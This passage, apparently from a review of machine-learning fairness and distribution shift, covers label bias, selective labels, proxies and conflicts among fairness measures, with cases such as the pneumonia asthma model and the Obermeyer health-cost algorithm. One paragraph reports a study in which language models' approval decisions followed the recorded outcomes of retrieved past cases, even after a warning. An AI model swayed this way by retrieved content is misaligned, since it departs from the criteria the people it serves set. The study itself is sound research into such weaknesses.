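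The evidence that hidden causes explain the changes in the real datasets is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found changes in the features, the base rate and the relationship between features and outcome in all eight datasets they examined. A shift in a hidden cause would produce this pattern, but so would a change in the mechanism. For example, American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household can qualify in one state but not in another. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suggest what the hidden causes might be, which gives plausible candidates but doesn't test them.

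Following their advice can also make a model less fair, a drawback they mention and then set aside. A feature that reveals a person's circumstances can help the model carry over to new people, but it may also reveal a protected attribute.

### When causal knowledge helps

Causal knowledge can still be a useful guide without excluding other features. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal map to build new features from existing ones. When the researchers artificially altered the data, the system's performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest systems that relied on correlations alone. However, they designed the alterations to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which favours a causal method. The tests on American census data are more informative because those shifts were real. The system kept 91% to 95% of its performance when the data changed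 from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018.

Nastl and Hardt cite a study by Nestor and colleagues as another promising case. Models trained on raw hospital records became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. Models stayed accurate when they used the same records grouped into clinical concepts, so that different measurements of one bodily quantity counted as one feature. The new system presumably changed how the data were recorded but not how patients' bodies worked.

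An organisation often has plenty of old data and a few labelled cases from the new population. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study what causal knowledge adds in that situation. One of their examples is a skin cancer model that has to work for patients with a different range of skin tones. One symptom looks different on different skin, so the model should leave it out. Another may or may not be affected. That leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes of the disease and one that also uses the second symptom. The builder can train both on the old data and use the new cases to choose between them.

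The choice is possible only if one candidate's error in the new population is sufficiently lower than the other's. Let Δ be that difference, n the number of labelled new cases and M the number of candidates. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that a careful procedure can find the best candidate when Δ is larger than roughly log(M)/n. Below that threshold, no procedure can do so reliably. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may require a Δ of around 1/√n. Ignoring constants, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 100 new cases with the careful procedure and could take about 10,000 with the simple one.

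With 30 features and a target error within 0.01 of the best possible, training on new cases alone takes on the order of 3,000 cases, and causal knowledge can cut that to about 30. This reduction requires a good candidate, enough old data and limits on how far the features have shifted. Kostin and colleagues also show that large changes in the mechanisms behind the features produce large differences between candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the new population is very different, which fits the simulations by Nastl and Hardt. A lender would have trouble using the result, though, because it may wait years for even 100 new loans to end.

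### Predicting a death and deciding on treatment

These comparisons all measure accuracy on cases where the prediction did not affect what happened. Decision rules are meant to affect what happens, and acting on a correlation can be dangerous even if it carries over perfectly to new patients. The standard example is a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) revisited in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

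One of the systems learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

Some invented numbers show what would follow from using the rule. Suppose that 1,000 asthma patients all receive intensive care and 50 of them die, a rate of 5%, compared with 11% for other patients. If hospitals had sent the same 1,000 people home, 200 would have died. The model's score of 5% is correct for patients treated as before. A hospital that sends home everyone with a score below 6% would turn 50 deaths into 200. It needs to know the risk if it sends the patient home, and the model estimates the risk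 under the old treatment:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})=5\%\qquad P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, if sent home})=20\%$$

Testing the model on held-out cases, or at another hospital that treated asthma patients the same way, would not reveal the problem, because those patients also received intensive care. Choosing only causal features might not help either. If Caruana and colleagues are right, asthma did lower the death rate, by leading doctors to treat patients more aggressively. A decision based on that correlation could remove the treatment that made it true.

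Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. About 11% of all these patients had died. The model adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features, which a doctor can inspect. It learned the same pattern for asthma. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that they also received earlier or more aggressive care. The records list symptoms, test results and medical history but no treatments, so the data can't confirm either explanation. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests recording the care patients received and retraining the model, after which asthma would probably appear to raise the risk.

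Without such data, someone has to correct the model by hand. Caruana and colleagues propose deleting asthma's contribution or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows an edit that gives asthma patients an average predicted risk, and calls this conservative because their true risk may be higher. These corrections rely on medical knowledge that the model could not have learned from the records.

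In the original project, a neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 on one dataset. The team judged the network too risky to use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they had no good way to find others like it. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment that made them look safe to send home.

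The invented lender is in a better position if it is only deciding whether to lend. All its records come from people who received a loan, so the 30% estimates what happens when it lends to someone with a missed bill. If it instead charges those applicants a higher interest rate, the records can't be used to estimate what will happen, because larger repayments could cause some people to default.

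## How past decisions and inequality enter a trained rule

In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma looked safe because doctors had treated them well. Mistreatment by others can also make people look risky in records, and a model trained on those records will learn that pattern too.

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 borrowers from each of two groups, with default rates of 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The gap has at least three possible explanations:

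- The records are accurate, and members of B really do default twice as often, perhaps because employers pay them less. This is accurate inequality.
- The two groups default equally often, but the lender counts more of B's late payments as defaults. This is label bias.
- The lender knows the outcomes only of people it accepted, and its staff turned away many of B's most reliable applicants. This is the problem of selective labels.

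The model learns the same gap in all three cases, and the gap also appears when the model is tested on held-out records. But the remedies differ. A better label removes the gap if the old label caused it, but not if the gap is real. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore see regulating discrimination as mainly a problem of attribution, or finding out where a disparity came from.

### When the records are accurate

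Suppose the two groups really do default at different rates. In both groups, 30% of people who have missed a bill default, as do 5% of everyone else. But members of B earn less, so 60% of them have missed a bill, compared with 20% of A. As a result, 20% of B and 10% of A default. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk score of 20% or more, it refuses 60% of B and 20% of A, even though every score is correct. More data or a more careful definition of default would not change this result.

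In 2020, the pandemic prevented exams in England, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict A-level grades, which universities use for admissions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, explain that the algorithm fitted each school's grades to its past results. This held down the grades of strong pupils at schools that had done badly, and it affected poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities more than others. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions. That helped the pupils concerned, but the past results were real, and raising grades did nothing about the unequal schooling behind them.

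Even when records are accurate, an organisation can change what it does with a score. The lender can't raise applicants' pay, but it could offer those with a missed bill a smaller loan instead of refusing them. Better data wouldn't resolve the objection that even an accurate rule compounds the injustice behind the gap.

### When the label measures something else

A label is biased if it measures what the decision-maker cares about less accurately for one group than for another. Labels often record earlier human judgments. Amsterdam's welfare screening model, for example, learned from the results of earlier investigations by city staff. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two further examples. Police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases American crime data against Black people, and patients with poor access to doctors have undiagnosed illnesses.

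In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured label bias in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The features came from one year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the next year.

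The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8.

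Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but transport, work and childcare can still keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors may also contribute. To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

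They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows the patients each model ranked in the top 3% of cases held out from training. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
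| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only moderately in how much cost or illness they identify, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one choice of label to another.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted conditions would have made it 26.9%.

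The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because the programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most from it, and they aren't necessarily the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding them would require estimating the programme's effect on each patient.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. With the original label, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

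In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, the company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but although cost was an accurate label for budgeting, it was a biased one for choosing who needed care.

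More than four years later, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He proposed that developers should not be allowed to claim that a model predicts health needs when it predicts costs.

Recorded decisions can also influence a model that wasn't trained on them. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), researchers gave seven language models a request to decide on and three past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised one model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. When the researchers warned the model that past decisions might be wrong and told it to decide by the written criteria, the increase was still 22 points. Recorded decisions influenced four of the seven models in this way.

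### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The health algorithm did not use race, so leaving out a protected attribute clearly doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A small example shows why.

Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups, A and B, actually default. Debt collectors pursue B harder and report another 10% of its borrowers, who paid late but in full, as defaulters. B's recorded default rate is therefore 20%, and A's is 10%. The lender deletes group membership from its records and trains a model on a single feature, the borrower's district. District 1 contains 80% of B and 20% of A, and everyone else lives in district 2.

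| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers from A | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Borrowers from B | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Recorded default rate | 18% | 12% |
| True default rate | 10% | 10% |

With a threshold of 15%, the lender refuses everyone in district 1, which is 80% of group B and 20% of group A. The district is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without being that attribute. In this example, the district carries no information about true default.

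The score for each district d depends on how biased the label is and on how much the district reveals about the group:

$$\text{score}(d)=10\%+10\%\times P(B\mid d)$$

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar formula for models that judge applications. It compares two versions of an application, one with a man's name and pronouns and one with a woman's. If the label favours men, a model that predicts the label as well as possible inherits a bias towards the man's version. The size of that bias depends on how much the application reveals about gender. The paper also shows that a model can treat the two versions differently even when the label is fair.

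Deleting the protected attribute can work in special cases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates lending with a biased label, where neither the features nor true repayment depend on the protected attribute. Deleting the attribute removes the disparity, but the other fairness constraints fail because they rely on the biased label. Deletion would also work in the district example if half of each group lived in each district. Both districts would then have a recorded rate of 15%, and the lender would treat the two groups alike, although it would overestimate everyone's risk.

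Real features usually carry some information about race, even when race itself is left out of the data. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied New York City bail decisions using an algorithm that had no data on race or ethnicity. It recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct before trial.

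Deleting the proxies as well may leave little data to work with, as Kusner and Loftus argue in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Even a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing, so a builder may have to choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

In the district example, keeping the group as a feature would have made things worse for B, because the model would have scored everyone in B at 20% and the lender would have refused them all. But someone who knows how the collectors behave can use the group to correct the label, for instance by counting each recorded default in B as half a default.

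Sometimes a model can make the correction without such help. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for pupils of one race. A model that has data on race can learn that these pupils get better college grades than their letters suggest. This works because the letters are only a feature, and the label, college grades, is sound.

### When earlier decisions hide the outcome

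To compare Black and white defendants who had the same potential for misconduct, Arnold and colleagues needed to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them, which nobody can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in lending, where researchers have found that testing credit models only on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

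Suppose 1,000 defendants have a previous conviction. After a short hearing, judges release the 500 who seem more reliable, and 100 of them miss their court date. Of the 500 kept in jail, 250 would have missed theirs. The recorded rate of missed court dates is therefore 20%, but the rate would be 35% if everyone were released. A model that learned the recorded rate would score all 1,000 at 20%, so a court that used it to release everyone who scored below 25% would release them all.

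The error arises because the judges noticed something at the hearing that isn't in the records. If they had used only the recorded features, released and detained defendants with the same features would have been alike, and one group's outcomes could have been used to estimate the other's. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction. Without an assumption such as that decisions depend only on recorded features, it can in general only narrow a model's performance to a range.

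Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes of defendants who were not released. New York's courts assigned judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, and some judges released far more people than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct from 27% of those they release, and judges who release 85% see it from 30%. Extending this trend in a straight line suggests that a judge who released everyone would see misconduct from 33%. Since every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, 33% is an estimate of the misconduct rate if all defendants were released.

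The real data covered cases from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those then missed court or were arrested again before trial. Arnold and colleagues first trained a conventional model on the released defendants, using 12 features such as previous convictions and the type of charge, but not race. Correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants reduced the average squared error for all defendants by about 12.5%.

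The correction hardly affected the racial gap, though. The conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The model had no data on race, so the whole gap came from the features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Bias in past policing and prosecution could produce such a difference. In a model that adds up weighted features, the total gap is

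$$\Delta=\sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k$$

where Γ is the difference in feature k between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and β is the weight that the model gives that feature. Arnold and colleagues subtracted Γ from each feature for Black defendants and trained the model again. This removed the gap, and the error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Selective labels had mainly cost accuracy, and the remedy for them would not have made the scores fair on its own.

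The result has two main limitations. No judge released everyone, so the estimates depend on how the line continues beyond the most lenient judges. A new arrest may also reflect police conduct as much as the defendant's, although the findings were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. Separately, American law may forbid the correction because it uses race explicitly.

Most lenders don't assign applicants to loan officers at random. Some guess the outcomes of rejected applicants and add them to the training data, a practice known as reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) found that reject inference has only modest potential to improve credit models, and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models is more promising. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example, in which everyone the model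 accepts has a good outcome, to show that retraining just once on accepted applicants alone can push a model to the most extreme weight its builder allows.

The problem arises in hospitals when a treatment decision determines whether anyone observes a patient's recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates out the patients whose recovery was not observed for this reason and compares the model's predictions for them with experts' guesses about what would have happened under a different decision. The guesses may be wrong, but ignoring these patients would leave the model untested on the cases that treatment decisions affected most.

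### Measures that preserve bias

A fairness audit can miss label bias if it treats the labels as correct. Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure bias preserving if a model that reproduced every label would always satisfy it, and bias transforming otherwise.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. It is bias preserving because the perfect model has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group. Predictive parity and calibration are bias preserving for similar reasons. Demographic parity requires the model to flag equal shares of each group, so the perfect model fails it whenever the groups' recorded base rates differ. Wachter and colleagues found that 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review were bias preserving.

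For the lender whose collectors pursue B harder, a model that predicted every recorded default would flag 2,000 members of B and 1,000 of A. Measured against those records, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. But half of the people it flags in B paid in full, so the lender would wrongly refuse 1,000 of B's 9,000 reliable borrowers, or 11%, and none of A's. An audit for demographic parity would at least show that the model flags 20% of B and 10% of A.

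Bias-preserving measures can still catch bias that a model adds to the bias in the labels. The district rule fails equalized odds even on the biased records, because it refuses 80% of B's recorded repayers and only 20% of A's. But with selective labels, a lender can't check equalized odds directly, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that demographic parity avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on outcomes.

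Wachter and colleagues argue that European non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. In their view, an organisation may have to justify using a bias-preserving measure where a significant disparity already exists, and they recommend bias-transforming measures instead.

The main objection is that departing from accurate records can lose the lender money and harm some of the people the policy is meant to help. In the earlier case where the gap is real, 60% of B and 20% of A have missed a bill. To bring B's refusal rate down to 20%, the lender would have to accept 400 more people out of every 1,000 who apply from B. Of those 400, 280 would repay and 120 would default, leaving them with debts they can't pay. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, the lender would lose 200 on these loans. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn about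 their own recommendation that blindly enforcing demographic parity in lending could bankrupt more people in disadvantaged groups and worsen inequality.

The 280 people who would repay are a benefit to weigh against those costs, and people can reasonably disagree about the balance. Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in algorithms because they quantify such trade-offs, so that someone has to make the choice openly.

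If the collectors caused the gap, an applicant from B is as likely to repay as one from A, so the lender loses nothing by accepting both groups at the same rate. The recorded default rates are 10% and 20% in either case, so the lender would have to look at how its collectors work to tell which case applies.

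## Which fairness measures still hold in a new population

An organisation usually checks a rule for fairness before deployment, on records it held out from training. The result may not apply to later applicants, even if the rule stays the same. Whether it applies depends on the fairness measure and on how the new population differs from the old one.

Three fairness measures are widely used, and each requires some rate to be equal across groups. In the table, Ŷ = 1 means the rule flags a person, Y = 1 means the outcome is true, and A is the person's group.

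| Measure | What must be equal across groups | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | $P(\hat Y=1\mid A)$ |
| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A)$ and $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A)$ |
| Predictive parity | The share of flags that are right | $P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,A)$ |

### Why the three measures conflict

Two formulas connect the measures. If a group has base rate π, true positive rate t and false positive rate f, then

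$$\text{share flagged}=\pi t+(1-\pi)f\qquad\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose two groups have different base rates and a rule satisfies equalized odds, so t and f are the same for both. The shares flagged then differ by (π_A − π_B)(t − f). Demographic parity therefore requires t = f, so the rule must flag people equally often whether or not their outcome is true. Such a rule fails predictive parity, because the share of its flags that are right equals each group's base rate, and the base rates differ. So with unequal base rates, no rule that flags anyone can satisfy all three measures. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, prove this and point out that it applies even to a perfect rule.

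A rule that makes no false positives can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, since all its flags are right in both groups. A rule that flags some people rightly and others wrongly cannot satisfy both when base rates differ. The best-known dispute of this kind, recounted in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), is over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups.

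Demographic parity and predictive parity can also coexist, but if the base rates differ between groups, the true positive rates will too. Suppose the base rates are 20% and 40%, and a rule flags 30% of each group, with half of those flagged in each group being true cases. The rule catches 75% of the true cases in the first group and 37.5% in the second. Garg and colleagues show that when both parities hold, the two true positive rates are always inversely proportional to the base rates.

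This exception disappears if calibration replaces predictive parity. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so two groups with different base rates can't have the same distribution of scores. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, a useful score can satisfy two of the three corresponding conditions on scores only if it predicts perfectly.

Equalized odds and predictive parity conflict as exact equalities, but in practice a small difference may be acceptable. Bell and Bynum (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that with a small margin of error, many models satisfy both measures, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, suppose the base rates in two groups are 20% and 25%. A rule could catch 72% and 68% of true cases in the two groups, respectively, and wrongly flag 19% and 22% of other people. Its flags would then be correct 49% and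 51% of the time, and no gap would be larger than 4 percentage points. But if the second group's base rate were 40% and the error rates stayed the same, 67% of that group's flags would be correct.

Smola and Smola also prove that passing any finite list of fairness measures can't certify that a rule is fair. They treat each measure as a comparison of two groups' averages for some function of the data. If the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will show a difference, even when the base rates are equal. But the theorem doesn't show that this difference matters morally. It would apply even if two groups of applicants differed only in the number of letters in their street names.

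### When only the base rates change

Suppose a hospital checks a disease model for equalized odds, and the disease then becomes more common in one group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, ask which fairness measures still hold after such a change. They assume label shift within each group, meaning that P(Y|A) can change but P(X|Y,A) stays the same.

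Equalized odds carries over exactly. Label shift leaves a frozen rule's true and false positive rates unchanged, as in the pneumonia example from Lipton and colleagues, and here this holds within each group. The formulas for the other two measures show that they depend on the base rate as well as on these two rates.

Suppose groups A and B both start with a base rate of 20%, and the rule has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in each. B's base rate then rises to 40%.

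| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 47% | 70% |

All three measures held before the change, but only equalized odds holds after it. The rule has not changed, and it still makes errors at the same rates in both groups. If a flag leads to a refusal, the two failures give the groups opposite complaints. Members of B can object that the lender now refuses a larger share of B than of A. Members of A can object that most of the people refused in their group would have repaid, while most of those refused in B would not.

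There is an exception in which demographic parity does carry over. Write Δ for the true positive rate minus the false positive rate in each group. The share flagged is then f + πΔ. If demographic parity holds both before and after the change, with the new base rates marked by a dash, then

$$f_A+\pi_A\Delta_A=f_B+\pi_B\Delta_B\qquad f_A+\pi_A'\Delta_A=f_B+\pi_B'\Delta_B$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

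$$(\pi_A'-\pi_A)\Delta_A=(\pi_B'-\pi_B)\Delta_B$$

So if the rule separates true cases from others equally well in both groups, the shares it flags stay equal only if the two base rates change by the same number of percentage points. Changing by the same proportion isn't enough. Suppose A is as before, while B has a base rate of 10%, a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. The rule flags 30% of each group. If both base rates double, it flags 40% of A and 35% of B. If both rise by 20 points, it flags 40% of each.

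Predictive parity has a different exception. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of the outcome in the group, multiplied by t/f:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,A=a)}{P(Y=0\mid\hat Y=1,A=a)}=\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}\cdot\frac{t_a}{f_a}$$

Predictive parity carries over to the new population only if the odds of the outcome have changed by the same factor in both groups. In the table, group B's odds rose from 1:4 to 2:3 while group A's stayed the same.

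In simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, the gap in equalized odds stayed at about 0.03 no matter how much the base rates changed, while the gap in the share flagged rose from nearly zero to more than 20 percentage points. They built the simulations to satisfy the assumption, so the results confirm the algebra. Real changes may not satisfy it. If a factory closure doubles the default rate in group B, the new defaulters may have clean credit records. If the rule caught only half of them, B's overall true positive rate would fall from 70% to 60%, and equalized odds would no longer hold.

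### Adjusting thresholds without new labels

An organisation can restore demographic parity in the new population before any outcomes arrive. Asiaee and Aryan propose a three-step procedure for this, which needs the old labelled records and each new person's features and group.

The organisation starts by estimating each group's new base rate. It can do this by applying the method of Lipton and colleagues to each group separately, using the share of the group that the rule now flags.

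Next, it corrects the scores. If p is the old score, and the group's base rate has gone from π to π′, the new score is

$$p'=\frac{w_1p}{w_1p+w_0(1-p)}\qquad w_1=\frac{\pi'}{\pi},\quad w_0=\frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}$$

In group B, w₁ is 2 and w₀ is 0.75, so an old score of 30% becomes 53%. The correction is exact if the old scores were calibrated within the group and only its base rate has changed.

Finally, the organisation picks a separate threshold for each group so that the rule flags the same share of each group. It tries various shares and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error. It can estimate the error without new outcome data because the true and false positive rates at each threshold carry over from the old records.

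In a simulation where the base rates of two groups swapped from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, this procedure cut the gap in the share flagged from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%. Asiaee and Aryan also tried choosing the thresholds without correcting the scores, and the gap was almost as small, at 2.3 points. The results are similar because the correction never changes the order of scores within a group, so the same people are above the threshold for any given share flagged. The correction mainly helps in choosing that share and estimating the resulting errors.

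Restoring demographic parity widened the gaps on the other two measures. The gap in equalized odds (the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates) rose from about 3 points to 15. The gap in the share of flags that were correct rose from 14 points to 23. The earlier example shows how this happens. The organisation has to raise B's threshold to flag only 30% of B again, perhaps until the rule catches 57% of B's true cases and wrongly flags 12% of the rest. If a flag brings extra medical care, sick members of B are now less likely to get it than sick members of A.

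The procedure also requires the organisation to know each person's group and to apply different thresholds openly. The law may not allow this, and the same is true of the correction that Arnold and colleagues tested on bail decisions.

### Which measure holds under which shift

Equalized odds carries over under label shift, but it isn't the most robust measure in general. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for each of three properties. In these conditions, S is the population a case comes from (training or new), V is the set of features the model uses, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

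| Property that carries over | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| The error rate among people with given features | $Y\perp S\mid V$ |
| The gap in demographic parity | $V\perp S\mid A$ |
| The gap in equalized odds | $V\perp S\mid Y,A$ |

Demographic parity, for example, still holds in a new population if each group has the same mix of features as before, even if its outcomes differ. Equalized odds still holds when a group's mix of features changes, as long as the change comes only from a change in the group's base rate.

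The lender's three shifts show how different these conditions are. Suppose that groups A and B both start out like the old borrowers, and that the lender refuses anyone who has missed a bill. B then goes through one of the shifts while A stays the same.

| Group B | Share refused | True positive rate | False positive rate | Refusals that are right | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 20% | 60% | 15.6% | 30% | All three |
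| Covariate shift | 40% | 80% | 32.9% | 30% | Predictive parity |
| Label shift | 24.4% | 60% | 15.6% | 49.1% | Equalized odds |
| Concept shift | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | Demographic parity |

Each measure holds under exactly one of the shifts. Under the concept shift, scrambled billing records make the rule useless for group B, but the lender still refuses a fifth of each group. Demographic parity therefore holds, and an audit that checks only that measure would not detect the problem.

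Predictive parity holds under the covariate shift here because everyone the lender refuses has the same score. A model with many features would flag people with different scores. If more of B's flagged applicants now scored 80% instead of 30%, a larger share of those flags would be correct, and predictive parity could fail. But scores that matched each person's true risk would still be calibrated.

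### Two medical models in new places

Real populations often differ in several ways at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category, from photographs. They used 12,024 training cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On held-out cases from the same service, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points.

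To find out why, they drew a diagram of which variables cause which, and tested whether each variable had the same distribution in both countries after balancing its causes. Three things had changed, and none of the requirements for fairness to carry over were met. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in America. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the skin conditions were more or less common in Colombia than in America. The photographs also differed, even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. Among older women with one common type of skin growth, for instance, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in America.

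The researchers' other model used intensive care records from one Boston hospital to predict which patients would stay more than three days. They trained it on patients from general units and tested it on patients from heart units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit. However, the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for that age group in the heart units, so comparing only the size of the gap would miss this reversal.

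They then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. There, the gap in accuracy between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, the same correction increased the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and the gap in equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.16. A correction can therefore improve fairness on every test an organisation is able to run and still make the rule less fair to the people it will be used on.

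Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the reason for a patient's admission, which the model did not have, affected nearly everything in the records. This would be another hidden cause of the kind Reddy and colleagues describe. Their main practical advice is to collect some data early from the places where an organisation plans to use a model, and to first run the model there without acting on its output. A small sample may fail to reveal a real change and the diagrams rest on assumptions, so the tests are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out.

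### Moving between states and between years

Two medical examples can't show how often fairness changes between places, but *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) allows a broader comparison. It provides datasets built from American census surveys, with versions for each state and year from 2014 to 2018. In one task, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

One study trained models on data from one US state and tested them on the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap in demographic parity both varied widely across states, and either could rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the state it was trained on could still violate it in others.

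Fairness changed less over time than between states. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap in demographic parity hardly changed. Models that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 also still did so in 2018. This is somewhat reassuring for an organisation that stays in one place, but the period was short and included no recession. Ding and colleagues don't explain why fairness was more stable over time. It may be because the relevant differences between groups change slowly within a country but vary widely between states.

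A stable gap can also be large. Without adjustment, a national model predicted high incomes at a rate 17.7 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people. Adjusting its thresholds reduced the gap to about 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. Training and adjusting a separate model for each state produced a similarly small national gap with 80.2% accuracy, which suggests that correcting locally is worthwhile where there are enough data.

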